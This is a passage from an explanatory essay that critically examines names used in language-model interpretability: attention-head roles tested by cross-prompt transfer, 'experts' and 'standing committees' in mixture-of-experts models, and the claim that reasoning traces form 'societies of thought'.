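- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read information about the task from the head's activity.
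- **Ablation reversal:** putting the head's own activity back into the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's activity into a different prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation there.

Researchers often present the first three tests together as evidence that a head has a particular role. Quirke asks whether heads that pass these tests also pass the fourth, as they should if a head carries an operation such as addition. He used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

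His example is clock arithmetic in Qwen, with questions that ask what time it is some hours before or after another time. Removing the five most relevant heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats. A probe could also read task information from the selected heads.

The leading head of the five was head 0 of layer 0. When Quirke removed it and then restored its normal activity at the question positions, this repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it only at the answer positions repaired 6%. Restoring all five heads at the question positions repaired 72%. On this evidence, it would be easy to call head 0 a "time-addition head".

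The transfer test shows why the name would be wrong. Suppose the first question asks for the time two hours after five o'clock and the second asks for the time two hours before it. If the head carries "add", moving its activity from the first question into the second should push the answer from three o'clock towards seven. The log-probability of the first question's answer did rise, by 1.209. But Quirke also ran a control in which both questions asked for the same operation, so there was no change of operation to carry over, and the corresponding score rose by 1.338. Candidate answers in an impossible format also became more likely. The head was moving general information about the first question, and nothing in the result was specific to addition.

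Without the control, the rise of 1.209 would have looked like a success. Other heads failed more plainly, as these cases show.

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired by restoring the question | Change in log-probability of the other question's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
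| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

A probe's success is especially weak evidence for giving a particular head a title. Quirke compared the selected heads with random heads from the same layers, and the random heads separated the kinds of question at least as well.

Testing whether a head is necessary could also mislead. Removing head 12 of layer 23 in Qwen lowered the probability of right answers more in arithmetic than elsewhere, so the head at first seemed selective for arithmetic. Quirke then counted mistakes on a larger set of questions. Removing the head made 9.2% of the arithmetic answers wrong, but also as many as 10.0% of the answers to the control questions, mostly those about clock times.

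The study has considerable limits. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Each type had 25 questions in a fixed format. The original transfer results lack complete estimates of statistical uncertainty. He tested heads, so an operation could still be in neurons, in a direction in the residual stream, or in a group of heads that he did not move together.

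The test might also have missed a portable operation if there had been one. When a prompt left the task unspecified, adding a known function vector to Qwen raised its success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which was the harder condition the heads were tested under. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, Quirke overrode an explicit instruction in only one of three training runs, because the other two had formed no strong signal to move. He therefore concludes that the four kinds of evidence do not always occur together, not that these models lack portable operations.

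A head that fails the transfer test may still be necessary because it keeps the question's context in a form that later layers can use. Quirke suggests this for some of the heads in Llama and Mistral. "Adder" would be a bad name for such a head.

The circuit in GPT-2 small has some evidence of the kind Quirke asks for. Wang and colleagues moved the output of the S-inhibition heads from altered sentences into the original ones, and the model's preference switched from "Mary" to "John". They also separated the effect of the name from the effect of the place, so they could tell which information had caused the switch. Their sentences all followed a few templates, so the result supports a role for these heads only in that task. Quirke calls some heads "prompt-side" and others "answer-side", according to where restoring their activity repairs the damage, but he warns against treating even these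 as general classes of head.

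## Experts and standing committees in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers chose most names for attention heads after testing them, but designers called other parts of a network "experts" before training began. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several groups of neurons where an ordinary transformer has one, and each group is called an expert. A small calculation called the router selects which experts process each token. The name "expert" suggests that the router sends a question about contracts to an expert in law and a question about cells to an expert in biology.

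Researchers who looked for such specialists found that the experts were less clearly divided by subject. In January 2026, one group concluded that the same few experts do most of the processing whatever the subject, and named them a "standing committee".

### How a router chooses

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, write the output y of an expert layer as

y = G(x)₁E₁(x) + G(x)₂E₂(x) + … + G(x)ₙEₙ(x), where G(x) = Softmax(TopK(x · W))

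Here x is the vector for one token, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. W holds the router's weights, and multiplying x by W gives one score for each expert. TopK keeps the K highest scores and drops the others. Softmax then turns the remaining scores into weights, as it does in an attention head.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has four experts and K is 2.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
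|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.54) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | not computed | – |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | not computed | – |

The layer's output is (0.73, 0.54). The next token's vector may give experts 3 and 4 the highest scores. Every layer has its own router and experts, so expert 1 in one layer is unrelated to expert 1 in the next.

The design is meant to save computation. Mixtral, the model Jiang and colleagues describe, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and selects two per layer for each token. It therefore uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters on any one token.

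Without some correction, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the others get too little training to be useful. Designers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of the experts during training (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*).

### From four vowels to the whole web

Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced experts in 1991, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They trained several small networks, along with a gating network that weighted them, to tell four vowels apart. Their training rule compared each network's answer with the correct one separately, so the network that did best on a case learned the most from it. "Local expert" was a fair description of the resulting networks, since some came to distinguish one pair of similar vowels and others the other pair.

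In today's language models, an expert is a fraction of one layer, and the router selects experts separately for each token. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that experts typically specialize by topic when the router assigns whole texts, and more narrowly when it assigns individual tokens. There are also far more topics than experts. Lasy and colleagues put the usual number of experts at 8 to 128 per layer, so each must process many kinds of text, which may or may not be related.

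The name "expert" can still fit when engineers build each expert for a particular field. *Self-MoE* (2024) describes a system with separate experts for areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. Its router sent coding tasks mainly to the coding expert. In most large models nobody assigns fields to the experts, so researchers have to test whether they specialize by field.

### What the routers sort by

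Jiang and colleagues thought some of Mixtral's experts might have specialised in fields like mathematics, biology or philosophy. They counted how often the router chose each expert on different collections of text, at the first, middle and last layers. The router chose experts in nearly the same proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The only exception was a set of artificially generated mathematics problems, for which the proportions differed slightly.

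Mixtral's router followed the form of the text. It often sent the word "self" in Python code through the same expert, and it did the same with "Question" in English. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert about 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports much more division by subject in its model, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. If the router ignored the subject, each expert would process 12.5% of the tokens in any collection. On scientific papers from arXiv, one expert in the first layer processed close to 100% of the tokens. On C4, a general collection of web pages, the model used its experts much more evenly.

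Muennighoff and colleagues also checked which words the router sent to each expert. In one layer, "Jesus", "God" and "Quran" went mostly to expert 7, and "brother", "daughter" and "husband" mostly to expert 3. Expert 4 received units such as "GHz", which explains why the router sent it a lot of text from arXiv papers and computer code but not from books. Much of OLMoE's specialisation by domain may therefore be specialisation by vocabulary, since domains use different words. The name "arXiv expert" would probably lead readers to imagine an expert in science rather than in units of measurement.

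The two models may differ because of how they were initialized. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that Mixtral's makers started from copies of a single trained network, a method called upcycling, which would leave the experts similar to one another.

Other results are mixed in the same way. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that experts divide little by subject or programming language, more clearly by human language, and very strongly by individual token, whatever the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found that context does matter in a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. The word "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday text and in code at the first layer, but to increasingly different ones in later layers. They think OpenMoE had not been trained enough.

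Later summaries of this work mention two more studies from 2025. According to *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Matthew Olson and colleagues found only a weak match between routing and human subject categories. Ka Man Lo and colleagues found that experts often respond to several unrelated things, as polysemantic neurons do.

Lasy and colleagues tested whether an expert covers one coherent subject. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would send input to a given expert. They had the features labeled and sorted the labels into about 50 clusters by meaning. They expected the 20 features to fall into one cluster if the expert covered a coherent subject, and into about 16.6 clusters if the features were a random assortment.

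The averages were 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, so an expert's features are more alike than a random set but still spread over many subjects. Expecting a specialist's features to fall in one cluster is a strict standard, though. With 50 clusters, an expert that specializes in medicine might easily have features in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs, and this method would count it as scattered. The result is therefore stronger evidence against very narrow experts than against broad ones.

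"Expert" is still used despite all this because designers apply it to any block of neurons behind a router, whatever the block turns out to do. As with "attention", no experiment could refute the name when it is used this way.

### How to find a committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (not the Wang and colleagues behind the GPT-2 circuit) studied groups of experts instead of single ones. They used OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts per layer, eight used per token) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 per layer, six used per token). DeepSeek's model also has two shared experts in each layer that process every token. Its designers added them to collect knowledge needed for all texts, so that the other 64 could specialise.

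The test material was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which the researchers grouped into nine domains such as chemistry, humanities and business. They defined a standing committee in four steps.

1. They ran each question through the model and recorded the routing weights in every layer, by default at the last token only.
2. They averaged each expert's weight over all the questions in a domain and ranked the experts.
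3. They kept the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token. With nine domains, that means at least eight.
4. For each expert still in the running, they calculated its average rank and how much the rank varied between domains. They dropped any expert that another one beat on these two measures together. The rest formed the committee.

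Suppose three experts pass the third step. Expert A has an average rank of 1.5 and a variance of 0.8, expert B has 2.5 and 0.2, and expert C has 3.0 and 0.5. C drops out because B has both a lower average rank and a lower variance. A has a lower average rank than B but a higher variance, so both stay and form a committee of two. But C was also in the top k in nearly every domain. These committees are small partly because the last step can discard experts that every domain uses.

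The overlap between domains was high. The researchers measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of experts on both of two lists divided by the number on either. The index averaged 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight with an index of 0.87 share about seven and a half experts, while two random lists of eight from 64 would share one on average.

Groups of two to five experts took up to 70.5% of the routing weight, a finding that drew attention. Most of this concentration follows from the overlap in selected experts. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the committee has four members and the model uses six experts per token. If the same six experts were selected every time and shared the weight equally, any four of them would take 66.7%. The same calculation comes close to the reported figure in other layers.

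| Model and layer | Experts used per token | Committee members | Their share if all experts used had equal weight | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 6 | 4 | 66.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 11 | 6 | 3 | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 8 | 2 | 25.0% | 29.7% |

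Committee members get somewhat more than an equal share of the routing weight, but there is no sign that a few experts crowd out the others the router chose. Routing weight seems to be spread similarly in other models. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) examined three models that process images as well as text, and the top-ranked expert did not average more than half the weight in any of them.

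Something similar applies to the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that Wang, Xu and colleagues borrowed from economics. It runs from 0, when every expert gets the same weight, towards 1, when a single expert gets all of it. They report averages of 0.896 for OLMoE, 0.921 for DeepSeek's model and 0.947 for Qwen3, and infer that a larger pool of experts strengthens the dominance of a few. But if each token uses k of a model's E experts, and the same k experts always shared the weight equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/E, which is 0.875, 0.906 and 0.938 for the three models. The differences between the models therefore come almost entirely from the fraction of experts that their designers had each token use.

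The full tables do not support the abstract's claim that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass across domains, layers, and routing budgets". They cover 90 layers, and the committee has more than half the weight in 15 of them, none of which are in OLMoE. In 21 of the 90 layers, the committee has a single member.

At the last token of an exam question, the router picks nearly the same experts whether the question is about chemistry or business law.

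### One token per question

The last token is an odd place to look for a difference between chemistry and law. People usually give MMLU questions to a model in a fixed format, with four lettered options followed by "Answer:". If Wang, Xu and colleagues used this format, the last token was the same in all nine domains, and the model's next task was always to produce one of four letters.

Other findings suggest that the fixed question format matters a great deal. OpenMoE's router depended mostly on the identity of the token. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the router in OLMoE's later layers depended more on the token the model was about to predict. A fixed format holds both constant while the subject changes.

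Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick add a mathematical reason. The router only multiplies a token's vector by a fixed table P, so for two tokens with vectors h₁ and h₂, the distance between their scores obeys

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores, and so mostly the same experts. (Very different vectors can also get the same scores, so the reverse doesn't hold.) If "Answer:" has nearly the same vector after every question, the router has no way to send it to a chemist. They suggest that committees may reflect shared syntax in the test material, or else something in how the models compute.

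Wang, Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the analysis on C4, whose text isn't in a question format. They ran 1,000 passages through DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in ten languages grouped as European, Asian, Middle Eastern and other. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the weight. So committees can appear without the multiple-choice format.

But the C4 committees mostly have different members. In the 14 layers that both analyses cover, the MMLU committees have 32 members in total. If both tables number the layers the same way, only 8 of those members are also on the C4 committee for the same layer. Chance would give about one, so there is some continuity. But three quarters of the MMLU members are not on the C4 committees, which counts against calling the committees "standing" when the text changes from exam questions to web pages. The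 C4 test also compared languages instead of subjects, so it can't show whether chemistry and law share experts in ordinary prose.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who worked with much longer texts, provide better evidence that different subjects can share experts. In deep layers, the model sometimes used almost identical experts while reading passages from unrelated domains, but the experts it used diverged once it began to write. A committee that Wang, Xu and colleagues found at the end of a question might therefore not last through the answer.

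This also explains how the same model can look specialised in one study and centralised in another. Muennighoff and colleagues counted every token in whole documents, so the tokens of an arXiv paper full of units and formulas went to different experts from those of a novel. Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded one token per question, at a point where all the questions may look alike. If a chemistry question and a law question each have 100 tokens, and the first 99 go to different experts but the final "Answer:" goes to the same ones, the overlap is almost zero when all the tokens are counted and 100% when only the last is.

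The earlier study found that OLMoE uses its experts fairly evenly on C4, a dataset of general web text. An expert that the router chose for every token would process 100% of the text, instead of the 12.5% that perfect balance would give, so OLMoE's committee members can't be in constant use there. They must be especially active at certain positions, and the end of an exam question may be one of them.

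As a control, the researchers could keep the questions and vary how they end, or keep "Answer:" and put random words before it. If the random words produced the same committee, the committee would be a response to "Answer:" and not to reasoning across nine domains.

### Changing the number of experts and masking the committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues ran two further tests of how robust and important the committees are. In the first, they made OLMoE use 4, 6, 12 or 16 experts per token instead of 8 and looked for committees again. With 6 experts per token, 39% of the original committee members remained, and with 4, 17% remained. With 12 and 16, less than 30% remained.

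They describe the share as peaking at the normal setting of 8, but that setting compares the committee with itself, so the share had to be 100%. The fall at 12 and 16 is more surprising, because letting in extra experts with worse ranks should rarely push out a member whose own rank hasn't changed. The ranks must have changed, presumably because each layer now passed a different vector to the next. OLMoE was trained at the setting of 8, so training hadn't prepared it for the others. The test shows that membership is fragile, so it doesn't support the claim that the committee persists across "routing budgets".

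The second test was a form of ablation on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers removed one layer's committee from the routing, rescaled the weights of the other experts and had the model answer MMLU questions. The intact model answered 39% correctly. This fell to 12% without the committee in layer 2, 9% without the one in layer 10 and 3% without the one in layer 26. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%.

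These losses are large for a change to a single layer. But the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare them with the effect of masking random experts, or experts outside the committee that are used just as often. Removing any heavily used expert might have done as much damage.

Their own results give some reason to suspect this. If the committee's importance came from its large share of the weight, masking a large share should hurt performance more than masking a small one.

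| Masked layer | Committee members | Their share of the weight | Correct answers after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 17% |
| 9 | 3 | 56.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 9% |
| 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 10% |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 7% |
| 20 | 2 | 34.3% | 6% |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 5% |

Masking one expert with less than a quarter of the routing weight did as much harm as masking three or four that together had well over half. The damage depended on the layer's depth and hardly at all on the committee's share of the routing weight. A disturbance late in the network leaves fewer layers to correct it, which could explain the pattern regardless of which experts the researchers masked.

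The scores also look too low for a model that has only lost its ability to reason, since guessing among four letters would get a quarter of the answers right. With layer 26 masked, the model answered 62% of the questions and got 3% of all the questions right, or about one in twenty of those it answered. Something had gone wrong with the form of the answers or the choice of letters, so the test can't show whether the masked experts had supplied reasoning, knowledge or just the tendency to reply with a valid letter.

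### What "committee" adds

A standing committee, in a parliament or a company, is a permanent group whose members meet, discuss many kinds of business and reach a joint decision. The comparison partly holds, because the model uses the same few experts for different subjects and the layer takes a weighted sum of their outputs, which is a little like a vote.

The other features of a committee are missing or untested. Experts in a layer all start from the same vector, and none receives what the others compute, so they don't confer. The definition also ranks each expert separately and doesn't require any two members to be active on the same question. In layers where every member has a large share, members must usually be active together, but this follows from the weights rather than from any measure of cooperation. In almost a quarter of the layers, the method finds a committee of one expert,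 which isn't a group.

Wang, Xu and colleagues extend the metaphor in their text, describing experts used across many domains as highly active parts that "simply refuse to specialize". However, the router decides which tokens an expert receives, and an expert chosen for every subject may still do different things for different subjects. Each expert in Mixtral contains 14,336 neurons, some of which could respond to chemistry and others to law. Lasy and colleagues propose that experts work in roughly this way, applying different operations to different kinds of input. Routing weights show how often the model uses an expert, but not what the expert does with the tokens it receives.

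The researchers also suggest that the committee acts as a "reasoning controller" and delegates knowledge of particular fields to experts on the periphery. Their evidence is a chart of which tokens repeatedly activated which committee members in at least three domains. These tokens included "Which", "What", "Suppose" and question marks, as well as "the", "a" and "in". Technical terms rarely activated one expert consistently.

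But a chemical symbol that appears only in chemistry questions could not meet the three-domain requirement, however consistently the router treated it. The chart's contrast between a core for reasoning and a periphery for knowledge is therefore partly a result of that requirement. The rest resembles an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues, who reported that a router often sends the same word, such as "Question" or "self", to the same expert, and took this as a sign of sensitivity to syntax. Nobody has shown that an expert controls a line of reasoning because it receives the word "Suppose", and the study did not test whether committee members send instructions to peripheral experts.

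A plainer statement would be that, at the last token of MMLU questions, the router in each layer gives high weight to nearly the same experts in all nine domains. That wording keeps everything the researchers measured and naturally suggests checking whether the same is true at other tokens. Readers who see the term "standing committee" may instead ask who is in charge and what the other experts are for.

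The name and the claim about a majority have nevertheless spread. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a different explanation, based on similar vectors, but still use the term "committee experts". They summarise this study and two related ones as finding a compact core that takes most of the routing weight in every domain. By the original study's count, no layer of OLMoE, one of the three models, has such a core.

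### The advice on load balancing

Wang, Xu and colleagues use the committees to argue that a load-balancing loss, which pushes the model to use all its experts equally, may work against the model's "natural optimization path" and waste training on peripheral experts that "lack fundamental reasoning capabilities". They recommend designs that explicitly support a core and a periphery.

The study doesn't measure any expert's reasoning capabilities. It also examines only finished models, as the researchers say, so it can't show what a different training penalty would have produced. Committees formed in OLMoE even though its developers used load balancing, and the even use of experts on C4 suggests that the balancing worked. Committees can form despite balancing because the penalty applies to the whole mixture of tokens in a batch, while a committee is a group of experts used at one position.

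Load balancing might even help cause different subjects to use the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show how with a simplified model in which each token's vector is the sum of a part that all tokens share and a part of its own. In the example with four experts, suppose the shared part adds 3 to the score of expert 1 and nothing to the others. The router would then choose expert 1 for almost every token, and the penalty would be high. Training lowers the penalty by changing the router until the shared part adds the same amount to all four scores. The choice of experts then depends only on each token's own part.

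The penalty trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, which includes the subject when a small batch covers only one. Lasy and colleagues reach the same conclusion more simply. If a batch contains only medical text and the penalty requires equal use of all the experts, medical tokens have to go to every expert.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think this could explain a 2025 observation by Qiu and colleagues that models balanced over small batches used the same experts for different topics. If so, the remedy would be to keep balancing, but over larger and more varied batches. The explanation is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches contained 4 million tokens and so presumably many topics, unless its makers calculated the penalty on smaller portions of each batch.

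*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) comes closer to testing the advice, because it compares models trained with different penalties. Models trained only to predict correctly spread each task over many experts, and so did models that also had a load-balancing loss. A third group had a penalty that tied tasks to experts, and its router sent each task mostly to one expert. All three groups reached similar accuracy, although the third was often slightly ahead when there were more experts. In these models, at least, training without the load-balancing loss did not produce a better division of tasks among experts.

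## Reasoning described as a society of voices

The "standing committee" was named for a pattern in routing weights. Other researchers have described a whole mind, or all the text a model writes while working on a problem, as a group whose members talk to one another. This idea is much older than language models, and its early versions were fairly clear about what the social words stood for.

### Demons and agents

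In 1959 the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a design for recognising patterns such as printed letters. Its "demons" are arranged in layers. Demons in one layer look for simple features, such as an upright stroke. In the next layer, each letter has its own demon, which shouts louder the more of that letter's features are present. A deciding demon then picks the letter whose demon is loudest.

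Suppose the picture shows an E, which has one upright and three bars. The demon for E finds all four of its features and shouts at a volume of 4. The demon for F looks for an upright and two bars, so it shouts at 3, and the deciding demon picks E. A demon is a function, a shout is a number, and deciding means choosing the largest number. Selfridge's design would work just as well with any other names.

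Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* presents a theory that human intelligence is built from "agents", simple processes with no minds of their own. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder switches on others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Builder contains no information about towers except which agents to switch on. "Society" refers to the connections through which agents activate or suppress one another. Minsky's terms are looser than Selfridge's, but he doesn't assume the intelligence he wants to explain, because no single agent is intelligent.

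Selfridge and Minsky both specified the members before describing how they interact. In 2026 a group of researchers instead started with text that sounded like a conversation and inferred the participants from it.

### Counting the speakers in a trace

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that such models do better on hard problems because their traces simulate an exchange among several perspectives. The name "society of thought" can suggest three claims, which need different evidence:

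- The traces read like dialogue.
- Writing like this helps a model solve problems.
- The network contains several agents that interact.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, read the traces and counted questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations. After adjustment for the problem and trace length, repeated question-answering was 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, the most closely related ordinary model. The corresponding difference for QwQ-32B was 45.9 points.

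Gemini's counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, at 0.76 where 1 is perfect agreement, but two raters can agree and still be counting something other than what the category's name suggests. In one published trace, a small model tries to make 14 from the numbers 3, 56, 66 and 44. The first passage tries four sums and notes each time that the result isn't 14, as someone checking sums alone might do. Gemini counted four conflicts of perspectives in this passage. With a second prompt, it counted four verifications there, and with a third, about roles in group discussion, it found no disagreement.

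Kim and colleagues report that two personas appear in this trace and show that they recognise themselves as a group by using the word "we". The second persona is introduced with one sentence, which says that none of the combinations seems to work. The word "we" appears in phrases like "we need to find", which mathematicians also use when they write alone.

To identify such personas, the researchers had Gemini estimate how many perspectives each trace contained. Gemini also filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective, described its expertise and assigned every part of the text to a perspective. In the trace for a chemistry problem, it found five, including a "Critical Verifier" with the lowest possible score for agreeableness. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an essay on the site LessWrong, estimates from a published chart that reasoning models averaged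 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models 1.4.

The researchers checked this method on transcripts of 1,196 human debates, after removing the speakers' names and running the text together. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86). Gemini attributed 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

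However, every debate had at least two speakers, so the check can't show how often Gemini mistakes one person's doubts and self-corrections for several speakers. Researchers who infer fear from an active amygdala similarly overlook how often it is active without fear. Gemini did find a single perspective in a trace from DeepSeek-V3, but that trace contained little conflict. Transcripts of people solving puzzles aloud by themselves would be a better control.

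The personality scores are even weaker evidence. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that the researchers validated them less rigorously than the other measures. The scores may also just redescribe the text, since a passage that rejects an earlier step will seem disagreeable.

The experiments support the claim that reasoning models' traces read more like dialogue than ordinary models' traces do, at least if "dialogue" includes a single writer asking questions and making corrections.

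### The feature that responds to "Oh!"

To find out whether this style of writing helps, Kim and colleagues examined a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They used a language model to judge how often each of the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 15 was active in conversational text. They chose feature 30939 from those that scored high. Gemini summarised it as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". It responds to words like "Oh!", and 65.7% of its activations were in conversational settings.

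The researchers then steered the model by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token:

h′ = h + s · d

Here h is the stream's vector at layer 15, d is the feature's direction and s is the strength. They tested the model on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target.

| Strength (s) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% |
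| 0 | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

At +10, all four conversational behaviours became more common, and so did verification and backtracking.

As a control, the researchers steered 300 random features that were more conversational than average and 300 that were less so, testing each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than the others, whereas feature 30939 had raised it by almost 28. Kim and colleagues conclude that conversational dynamics drive the improvement, but the control suggests that most of the gain comes from something more specific to feature 30939. However, the conversational features in the control only had to be above average, so many may have had little to do with conversation.

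The published examples suggest that the steered model may do better because it keeps trying for longer. When asked to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77, the unsteered model soon gives up and offers an expression containing numbers it wasn't given. The steered model makes a long series of attempts, often writing "Wait" and "Hmm", until it reaches (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. Extra attempts help in Countdown because a failed attempt carries no penalty and a correct answer is easy to recognise. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), six attempts would solve 26% of the puzzles and fifteen would solve 54%.

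The researchers adjusted for the length of the trace when they compared behaviours, but the accuracies in the table are unadjusted percentages. In a statistical model, strategies such as verification accounted for about a fifth of the gain, and a "direct" effect of the feature accounted for the rest. That direct effect would include anything the researchers didn't measure, such as the number of attempts. Limiting the steered and unsteered models to the same number of attempts would show how much of the gain is left.

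### Dialogues and monologues as training material

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, rewarding only right answers and the correct format. Over 250 steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-answering and conflicts of perspective also became more common, though neither was rewarded. This suggests that such writing is useful, but Gemini would also count more "conflict" in a model that had only learned to check its sums.

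A better test varied what the model learned before this training. Some copies first learned to imitate 500 dialogues between personas, such as an extrovert mathematician and an analytical engineer, while others learned from monologues that solved the same problems. At step 40, the Qwen models that had started with dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for those that had started with monologues. The two groups ended with similar scores, but in a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the copies that had started with dialogues solved 40% at step 150 and those that had started with monologues about 18%.

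*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* calls this perhaps the strongest evidence that dialogue improves reasoning, on the grounds that only the format differed. But in the published samples, only the dialogue includes a mistake. The monologue goes straight to the answer (30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32) and confirms it. In the dialogue, the personas get 5 × 4 = 20, notice that they need 32, and recalculate. If these samples are typical, only the dialogues taught the model to recover from mistakes. Monologues with the same mistakes and corrections would be a fairer comparison.

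For the Llama model, the researchers put all the personas' reasoning in a single block, and the dialogues still helped. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on giving each speaker a separate block.

Models first trained on Countdown dialogues also learned to recognise false political claims faster than models with no preparatory training. The researchers did not compare them with models trained on monologues, which might have learned just as fast.

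There is fair evidence that training small models on dialogues like these helps them learn to solve puzzles. The experiments don't show whether the benefit comes from having several voices or from the mistakes and corrections in the dialogues.

### Whether the network contains several agents

None of these experiments tests whether several agents interact inside the network. The network produces the whole trace with a single set of weights, one token at a time, but it could still keep a separate internal state for each of several characters. To show that it does, researchers would have to find those states, check that they stay distinct throughout a trace, and change one to see how the others respond.

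Kim and colleagues' evidence from inside the model concerns the variety of features it activates. When they turned up feature 30939, reasoning traces activated about 316 more personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related ones, after adjustment for length. These categories are very broad. A language model sorted the features by their automatically generated labels and classed almost half of all 32,768 as related to expertise, including features for programming terms. One of the "personality" features is labelled "informal expressions of confusion or frustration", and a text full of "Hmm" would probably activate it however many agents were involved.

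Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked more directly for roles inside four models, though they didn't repeat the earlier experiments. They defined eight personas, such as a planner, an explorer and a verifier, and found a direction for each by comparing the model's activity under prompts that encouraged the role with its activity under prompts that discouraged it. They then checked whether the most active directions in a paragraph matched the role a language model had assigned to that paragraph.

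The match was weak. In two of the four models, ranking the roles by how common they were, without looking at the network, worked better than using the directions. The eight directions also overlapped so much that they amounted to only about two to four independent ones, and they did not clearly predict right answers better than random directions. Better methods might still find separate agents, but these results are not evidence that there are eight. Herrmann and colleagues call the changing pattern of activity a "polylogue" and say the word does not imply "discrete agents or voices".

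### The form of an argument without the speakers

A simpler explanation is that the model learned the patterns of written arguments. Its training text contains forum threads, interviews, textbooks that raise and answer objections, and passages in which writers change their minds. From these, a model can learn that a correction usually follows "Wait, that can't be right". Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input for the next token, so writing that phrase makes a correction more likely. Training that rewards right answers would then make the phrase more common. Under this explanation, the phrase helps the model reason without a second speaker being involved.

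*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* lists this as one of several explanations that fit the evidence. Another is that the model does represent characters who reason and exchange ideas. A third is that the model forms competing hypotheses internally, and combining them into one text makes them look like a conversation.

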